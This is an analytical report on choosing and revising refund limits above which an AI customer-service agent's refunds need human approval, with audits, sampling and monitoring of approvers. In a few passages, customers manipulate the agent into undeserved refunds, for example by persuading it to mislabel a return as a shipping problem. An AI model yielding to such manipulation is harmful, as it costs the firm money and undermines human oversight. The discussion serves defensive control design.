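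Rate limits, like the condition that Stripe offers, can respond faster than a daily budget. They cause few false alarms if the firm sets them well above ordinary variation. If requests arrived at random and evenly around the clock, the invented firm's agent would pay about 13 refunds an hour without review. A limit of 20 an hour would still trip about 21 times a month by chance, while a limit of 30 would almost never trip. Real requests bunch up during the day, so a firm should base its limit on its busiest normal hours. No rate limit will catch a customer who makes one false claim a week.

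### Random reviews below the limit

Customers can't be sure of avoiding review by staying just below a limit if refunds there also have some chance of review. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) studies a tax authority that can learn a person's true income only by paying for an audit, and shows that the same analysis applies to insurance claims. It finds that, under very general conditions, the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

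Random reviews are expensive if they cover refunds of every size. Reviewing 5% of the refunds that the invented firm now pays automatically would cost about $2,140 a month and directly prevent about $390 of loss, assuming the original 3% rate of unwarranted refunds. Most of those reviews would be of refunds under $50. It would make more sense to review one in five refunds between $100 and $250, where false claims are now concentrated.

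That would mean 200 reviews a month. If 6% of claims were unwarranted, the reviews would net the firm $180. If the chance of a review deterred enough people to lower that rate to 5%, the reviews would only just cover their cost, but the firm would receive $1,500 less in false claims. The size of this effect is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it for refunds.

The deterrent effect of review may be small for people who make only one false claim. With a one-in-five chance of review and a 60% catch rate, a false claim succeeds 88% of the time. If refusal has no other consequence, a false $150 claim is worth $132 on average to the claimant. Getting caught would have to cost the claimant more than $1,100 to make the claim unattractive, and losing a shop account rarely costs that much. Repeat claimants are more likely to be caught. Someone who made ten such claims would have about a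 72% chance of at least one refusal, after which the firm could look at the other nine.

Code outside the model should make the random choice. The result should stay with the order, because otherwise a customer could withdraw a held request and try again.

A firm could also reward honesty by giving a $5 credit to customers whose refunds turn out to be fine after a random review. At 200 reviews a month, the credits would cost a little under $1,000, which is more than the labor, so the firm would have to believe that they kept customers from leaving. Fagart and Picard (1999) show in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* that, under certain assumptions about the policyholder's attitude to risk, the best insurance contract pays somewhat less on unverified claims than on verified ones. A shop can't reduce a refund that it owes by law, but it could offer a smaller goodwill credit immediately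 or a larger one after a check.

Random selection also suits a firm with too few approvers. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider someone who can check only a fixed number of claims, and their best scheme includes random audits of claims above a cutoff. A refund manager could let the chance of review rise gradually with the amount, from zero at $100 to certainty at perhaps $400. An extra dollar would then barely change the chance of review, so requests would have no obvious amount to cluster around. But approvers would miss some refunds between $250 and $400 that are worth reviewing, and staff would find it harder to explain to a customer why one refund was held and another wasn't.

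### Limits that vary with risk

A firm can also set different limits for different requests, such as $50 for customers with many recent refunds and $750 for losses the carrier has confirmed. This makes the limit harder to learn, because customers can infer little about their own limit from another customer's experience. But people can adapt by building up a clean record first.

The main objection is that it's unfair. Two customers each ask for $150 for a missing parcel. One gets the money in seconds and the other waits overnight because of a score they can't see and may not deserve. Thieves may take more parcels from buildings without a secure lobby, so an honest tenant there can end up with the same record as a dishonest customer elsewhere. Even a good rule of this kind will mostly delay honest people. When 15% of the requests in a group are unwarranted, the other 85% come from people who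 did nothing wrong.

Supporters of risk-based limits can reply that a single limit isn't neutral either. With a $250 threshold, 485 of the 500 requests that the hypothetical firm holds each month are legitimate, while some much more doubtful small claims are approved without human review. Risk-based limits could prevent the same loss while delaying fewer honest customers. A customer whose request is held also faces only a delay and a review, which is much milder than automatic refusal.

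This reply is convincing when the rule depends on the facts of the order or on what the customer has done. It's much weaker when the rule uses the customer's neighborhood, age or writing style, since the customer then waits because of other people's behavior. A firm can leave those traits out of the score, but a customer's refund history may still reflect where they live, so the firm should also compare how often honest customers in different groups have to wait.

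If approvers review only customers with high scores, they will find unwarranted refunds only among those customers, and the records will seem to confirm the score even if it is a poor predictor. Random reviews of low-scoring customers are the best protection, because they show whether the firm is missing unwarranted refunds among them.

A firm can't easily be open about its limits, because explaining them in full would show people how to stay under them. It can still tell a customer that a person is checking the request because of, for example, several recent claims, and invite them to send a photo or a delivery notice. An honest customer can provide that evidence without knowing the dollar amount.

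## How firms choose a starting limit and revise it

A firm has to set its first limit before its AI agent has issued any refunds, when it has almost no measurements to base the limit on. No retailer seems to have published the limit it sets for its own AI agent, so firms probably can't use each other's limits as a guide. Software companies mostly explain how to enter a limit and leave the amount to the firm. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* covers reviewers, timeouts and what to tell the waiting customer, but suggests no dollar figure.

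### Where $50, $100 and $200 come from

Example refund limits in product announcements vary widely, even for one product. In December 2025, AWS launched a tool that checks an agent's actions against a firm's rules. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* quotes an AWS vice president's example of a $100 limit, with larger refunds going to a person. The sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* has a $200 limit, and Amazon's own announcement of the launch uses $1,000. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses $500. Its text allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample code allows only those below $500, so a firm that copied the code would block a refund of exactly $500.

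In a 2024 demonstration built around the department store Saks, a Salesforce presenter said a retailer wouldn't want an AI agent to immediately authorize a refund of more than $5,000. The figure was the presenter's illustration, and there's no sign that Saks uses it.

Advice for shops gives lower figures. Simba Voice's *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns* recommends starting at $50 for ordinary returns and $100 for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault. *How to automate refunds with AI without giving money away* includes a sample policy that sends any refund over $200 to a person. Kira, who wrote it, builds refund agents at eesel, which sells them. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, someone building an agent proposes a cap of $200 or the value of the order.

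The commonly suggested figures of $50, $100 and $200 come mostly from vendors and developers' posts. They are conventions, and none of these sources shows a calculation behind its number. The choice still matters, because the invented firm loses $5,535 a month with a $50 threshold and gains $1,125 a month with a $1,000 threshold.

Simba Voice's higher limit for shipping problems makes some sense, because a loss that the carrier confirms is less likely to be a false claim. But in its sample code, the model supplies the reason for the refund, so a customer can double the agent's limit by persuading it that a return is a shipping problem. The code should take the reason from the carrier's records.

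Stripe's default starting limit is zero, so every refund that an agent requests with a tagged key waits for a person's approval unless the firm changes the rule. That is sensible for the first few days. If the invented firm never changed it, reviews would cost $32,130 a month more than the losses they prevented.

### Copying the limit for staff

Many firms already have a limit for human staff, and Kira recommends writing down the staff refund policy and giving it to the agent. This works well for rules such as a 30-day return window, but less well for the dollar limit, because the right limit depends on who makes the mistakes and what a review costs.

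Suppose a shop manager near the cash registers can decide on a refund in two minutes, with little annoyance to the customer. With the invented firm's other inputs, that review costs $1.70 and the break-even amount is about $94. The person who approves the AI agent's refunds at the same firm takes five minutes and keeps customers waiting longer, so the agent's break-even amount is $250. A $100 limit copied from the shop would be much too low for the agent, even if it made as many mistakes as the cashiers.

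Refund limits set for cashiers probably don't suit AI agents. A shop may limit cashiers partly to prevent theft, which isn't a worry with an agent, but an agent can repeat one misunderstanding in hundreds of conversations overnight.

A staff limit also usually comes with other controls. The University of British Columbia tells its departments to log each card refund with a reason, have management review the log at least weekly, and not let the people who process payments reconcile them. A firm that copies only the dollar limit omits the controls that would catch improper refunds below it.

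A firm that calculates its limit starts with the break-even formula and the agent's own record. A new agent has no record, so the firm has to create one.

### Trying the agent before it can pay

The cheapest trial is a replay, in which the agent processes old requests that staff have already closed. Kira suggests running a few thousand, then counting how many refunds the agent would have approved, how many it would have passed to a person, and where it would have been wrong. The firm can also use the refund amounts from the replay to work out how many reviews each possible threshold would create.

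Past staff decisions are a poor standard for judging an agent because they can contain mistakes. If staff paid every customer who falsely reported a missing parcel, an agent that did the same would match them perfectly. Firms should therefore recheck a sample of the requests on which the agent and staff agreed, as well as all those on which they differed.

Vendors' trial results need the same care. Kira reports that staff at one company rated 93.8% of the agent's drafts on returns and refunds useful, and that an agent sorted a German jewelry retailer's messages with 93% accuracy. Neither number measures the rate of unwarranted refunds. An employee may find a draft useful and still have to take $20 off the refund.

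Replays also can't show how customers respond to the agent. To learn that, a firm has to let the agent talk to real customers and propose refunds without being able to issue them. Perrott describes one way to do this when the firm hasn't finished connecting the agent to its refund system. The agent runs the conversation, and an employee makes the payment by hand.

For the trial to be informative, that employee should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, because people tend to go along with on-screen suggestions. A second employee can then settle any cases where the employee and the agent disagree. The invented firm would pay its usual $4.00 per request for staff plus $1.00 for the agent, so a trial on 1,100 requests would add about $1,100 to its normal costs, not counting the second employee's time.

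The log-only setting in AWS's tool records what a rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. An agent with a working refund tool could still pay a $2,000 refund, and the software would only record that the $1,000 rule would have stopped it. The setting is useful for counting how many requests a new limit would catch, as long as another control prevents improper refunds.

Fin's simulations, which test a procedure with an invented customer, also don't test whether the approver decides well. The tester types in the approver's answer beforehand, such as "Approved: true", so the simulation checks what the agent does after a decision. If the tester leaves the answer blank, the simulation runs as though nobody had responded, which is also worth testing.

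Before the agent goes live, the firm should also list every action that can return money. In Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions*, for example, an agent that swaps an item in a shopper's order automatically refunds the difference if the new total is lower. A limit that covers only requests labeled "refund" might miss such a refund.

### Starting low

Once the agent can pay refunds on its own, setting the limit too low is safer than setting it too high, as long as approvers catch a good share of the bad refunds. Kira would start with refunds under $50 that are still within the return window, have an employee approve each one for a week, and then let the agent pay the types it handles well without approval.

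A week is long enough to find misread policies but too short to find most fraud. The hypothetical firm gets about 1,500 requests under $50 in a week, and around 45 of the refunds would be unwarranted. But an empty return box may take two weeks to reach the warehouse, and the carrier may take longer to trace a parcel. The firm should wait for the warehouse and carrier records before it concludes that the first week's refunds were sound.

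A low limit should also have an end date. Compared with a $250 limit, starting at $100 would cost the invented firm an extra $1,800 a month, and starting at $50 would cost an extra $8,280 a month. That is reasonable for a month of protection against an unknown agent, but expensive if the limit stays in place for a year because nobody reviewed it.

During that period, the firm can replace its guesses with its own records.

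| Input | Where to find it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted rate | Rechecks of a random sample of refunds | False claims that leave no evidence |
| Catch rate | Planted test requests and second checks of approved refunds | Approvers who recognize the tests |
| Share truly lost | Resale records and card disputes that follow refusals | Treating returned goods as worthless |
| Labor cost | Time spent on each request, multiplied by hourly pay and benefits | Requests left open over lunch |
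| Delay cost | Repeat contacts and later purchases | Comparing customers who differed before they waited |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals that a second person overturns, and those customers' later purchases | Customers who leave without appealing |

### Looking below the limit

The first row is the hardest to fill in because ordinary reviews show the unwarranted rate only above the limit. With a $250 threshold, the invented firm's approvers see only 500 of its 10,000 monthly refunds. If false claims for $80 tripled, the approvers' records would not show it.

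The firm therefore has to recheck a random sample of the refunds that its agent pays without review. Simba Voice recommends weekly spot checks but doesn't say how many. Statistics gives an answer:

sample size = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / m²

Here q is the expected unwarranted rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Estimating a 3% rate takes about 1,100 cases for a margin of one percentage point and about 4,500 for half a point.

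At five minutes each, 1,100 rechecks cost the invented firm $3,300, which is more than its reviews gain in a month. Because the customers already have their money, the firm can spread the rechecks over a year without making anyone wait. It would do about 92 a month, at a monthly cost of $275, but combining a year of results could hide differences between good and bad seasons.

Even that sample leaves the true rate quite uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, the break-even amount could range from $375 (at 2%) down to about $188 (at 4%).

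The mix of refunds in the sample also matters. In a purely random sample, only about 116 of the 1,100 cases would be refunds of $100–250, the ones the firm would start reviewing if it lowered its threshold. The firm would do better to draw 400 cases from that band alone. Reviewing a $150 refund pays for itself if more than 5% of such refunds are unwarranted, so the firm needs to know only whether the rate is above or below 5%. Finding 12 unwarranted refunds among the 400 would be good evidence that reviews in that band would lose money, because a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or fewer less than one time in twenty.

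No recheck will find every false claim, but the formula uses only the product of the unwarranted rate and the catch rate, which the firm can measure directly. Approvers review a sample of paid refunds as if they were held requests, and a more careful check then establishes which of their refusals were right. At the invented firm, the result should be about 1.8%. Because this rate is lower than 3%, the firm would need around 1,900 cases to measure it with the same relative precision.

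Automatic scoring is a weak substitute. The AWS tool can sample live conversations, have a language model score them for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and raise an alarm if, for example, customer satisfaction falls by more than 10% in eight hours. But a customer who persuades the agent to issue an undeserved $200 refund is likely to be very satisfied, so an agent that became too generous might not trigger any alarm.

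### Measuring what a hold does

A firm can find unwarranted refunds by rechecking them, but rechecks don't show how many customers it loses by making them wait. To estimate that, the firm has to compare customers whose refunds it held with similar customers whose refunds it paid at once.

Assigning limits at random is more reliable. The hypothetical firm could give half of its customers a $100 limit and the other half a $250 limit, then compare the outcomes for customers who requested refunds between those amounts. It should randomize by customer rather than by request, so that a customer who makes two similar requests doesn't get one paid instantly and face a long wait for the other. If the firm's current estimates are right, the experiment would cost about $900 a month.

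A firm could measure some effects quickly. If 10% of customers who were refunded immediately contacted the firm again, compared with 30% of those who waited, about 60 requests in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Changes in repeat purchases would still take many months to measure.

Both groups share the same approver, however, so the experiment would make the $100 limit look less annoying than it would be if everyone had it. During office hours, the average wait is 2 minutes when all customers have a $250 limit and 18 minutes when all have a $100 limit. With half the customers on each, it would be about 5 minutes.

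A firm can also estimate the effect of waiting for approval without an experiment, using records it already has. With a $250 limit, a customer owed $255 has to wait and one owed $245 does not, though the two are probably much alike. If customers just above the limit buy less often afterward than those just below it, the wait is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

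The hypothetical firm would learn little from comparing refunds just below and just above its $250 limit. Suppose it gets 60 refund requests a month within $25 below the limit and 50 within $25 above it. After a year, a simple comparison could reliably detect a fall in the repeat-purchase rate only if it was about eight percentage points or more. The result would also apply only to refunds near $250, and customers owed $1,500 may react quite differently.

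The comparison becomes misleading once customers know the limit and requests cluster below it. Suppose 50 more customers a month start asking for slightly under $250, most of them regulars who have learned how to avoid the wait. If 70% of these regulars buy again, compared with 40% of everyone else, the average just below the limit rises to about 54%. The firm would conclude that holding a refund drives away 14% of customers, even if it drives away none. If the newcomers were mostly fraudsters who never ordered again, the firm would instead underestimate how many customers it loses by holding refunds.

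A firm can reduce the problem by using only refunds of whole orders, because the customer can't choose the amount after buying. It should still check for popular prices such as $249, since buyers of those products may differ from buyers of $260 products. Random assignment avoids both problems.

### Signs that the limit needs another look

After the first few months, firms risk forgetting about the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the August 2026 paper that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any visible failure. It recommends that organizations cap each reviewer's workload at each level of risk and track how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, how often reviewers escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they catch. The paper leaves the numbers to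 each organization.

The number of refunds an approver can review carefully limits how low a firm can set its threshold. If tests showed that the invented firm's approver became careless after 60 reviews a day, a $250 threshold would be workable because it would require only about 25 reviews per working day. A $100 threshold would require about 75, so the firm would need a second approver before lowering it that far.

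Planted errors are fake requests that an approver ought to refuse. The paper also suggests reusing old cases, by comparing what reviewers decide under their normal workload with the answer someone reaches when given plenty of time. The invented firm could add 25 planted requests a month for about $75 in labor, and after four months it would know its catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Measuring the rate from real cases would take far longer. But planted requests raise the share of bad requests in the queue from 3% to about 8%, and may keep the approver more alert than usual.

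Most warning signs have more than one explanation, and raising or lowering the limit is often the wrong first response.

| Change at the invented firm | Possible reasons | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest request has waited over one working day | A burst of requests, or an absent approver | Find another approver |
| Reviews rise from 12 an hour to 20 | A better screen, or skimming | Compare planted errors caught |
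| Refusals rise from 14 a month to 28 | More unwarranted refunds, or a stricter approver | Have a second person recheck the refusals |
| Refusals fall from 14 a month to 4 | A better agent, or approval without reading | Compare planted errors caught |
| Planted errors caught fall from 60% to 40% | Overload, boredom, or harder tests | Reduce the workload, then recalculate |

The changes in refusals in this table are too large to be chance, but a month with 10 or 18 refusals would be ordinary. A firm that changed its limit every time the count changed would be reacting to noise. If the catch rate settled at 40%, the break-even amount would rise to $375.

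Some events call for a review before any number changes. A new model is the clearest case, because the firm's sample of 1,100 refunds came from the old one. Intercom's *Train Fin to resolve complex queries* explains that firms can save simulations and run them again whenever they edit a procedure. Firms should also run the same set of old requests through every new model, then take a fresh sample of live refunds. A firm that rents its agent should ask the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

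Before the holidays, the firm should estimate how many reviews it can handle and decide what it will do if more arrive. When a new fraud pattern appears, such as a sudden rise in customers reporting empty boxes, the firm should usually hold only those claims for review instead of lowering the limit for everyone. If the claims are for $60 each, reviewing them pays for itself when more than one in eight is false.

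Software can make some of these changes by itself, but they don't always help. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a post about the AWS tool, mentions that an agent's permissions can narrow automatically when a person is no longer engaged. That makes sense for an agent that could delete a database, but a refund agent with this setting would hold the most requests at night, when nobody is there to review them.

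### Should a person approve every payment?

Some firms expect to raise the limit as the agent's record improves, while others want a person to approve every payment permanently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends human oversight of large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Lilly Tech Systems' *Refund eligibility check* says, "Nobody should let an agent move money." In its design, the agent reads the order, applies the policy and cites the relevant clause, and an employee makes the decision with one click. *AI for refund requests in 2026*, from the vendor eesel, advises turning on human approval for refunds but also paying small ones automatically.

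The best reason to raise a limit is that the agent is making fewer mistakes, which makes each review worth less. If the hypothetical firm's rate of unwarranted refunds fell to 1%, the break-even amount would rise to $750. Continuing to review every refund above $250 would then mostly delay honest customers and give approvers a long run of correct requests, making it harder for them to stay attentive.

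The best reason to have a person approve every refund is that an agent's good record reflects only the attacks people have already tried. Someone may invent a new trick next month, and it may work in every conversation until a person notices. Refunds are also difficult to recover. AWS advises requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, which on a strict reading would include a $20 refund.

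Accountability is also a consideration in setting the limit. PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), on decisions in banking, holds that an institution removing a manual approval must be able to explain its confidence and defend the decision. Hinojosa argues that if courts hold firms to their chatbots' promises, firms will have a reason to keep meaningful oversight of customer service instead of passing the cost of cheap automation to consumers. But an employee who clicks "approve" 500 times a day provides little oversight, even though their name is on record. A firm probably has a better defense if it can show its samples, its catch rate and the reasoning behind its limit.

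Reviewing every refund would be too expensive for a firm as large as the hypothetical one. It would cost about $34,900 a month more than a $250 threshold. If approvers catch 60% of unwarranted refunds, new attacks would have to add about $58,000 in false claims every month to justify the extra cost. A daily budget and an hourly rate limit would contain a sudden attack for far less.

A small shop with 50 refund requests a month of the same average size would spend $225 a month to review them all and would prevent about $64 of loss. The net cost would be about $160 a month, but the owner would not have to estimate anything. Collecting 1,100 cases would take the shop almost two years, and by then it would probably have changed its AI agent.

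Raising the limit also removes evidence about the agent's mistakes. When the invented firm moves from $250 to $500, approvers stop seeing the refunds in between, and customers who receive money they weren't owed won't complain. The random sample has to expand to include those refunds on the day the limit changes. Otherwise, the agent's record will seem to improve because fewer of its refunds are checked.
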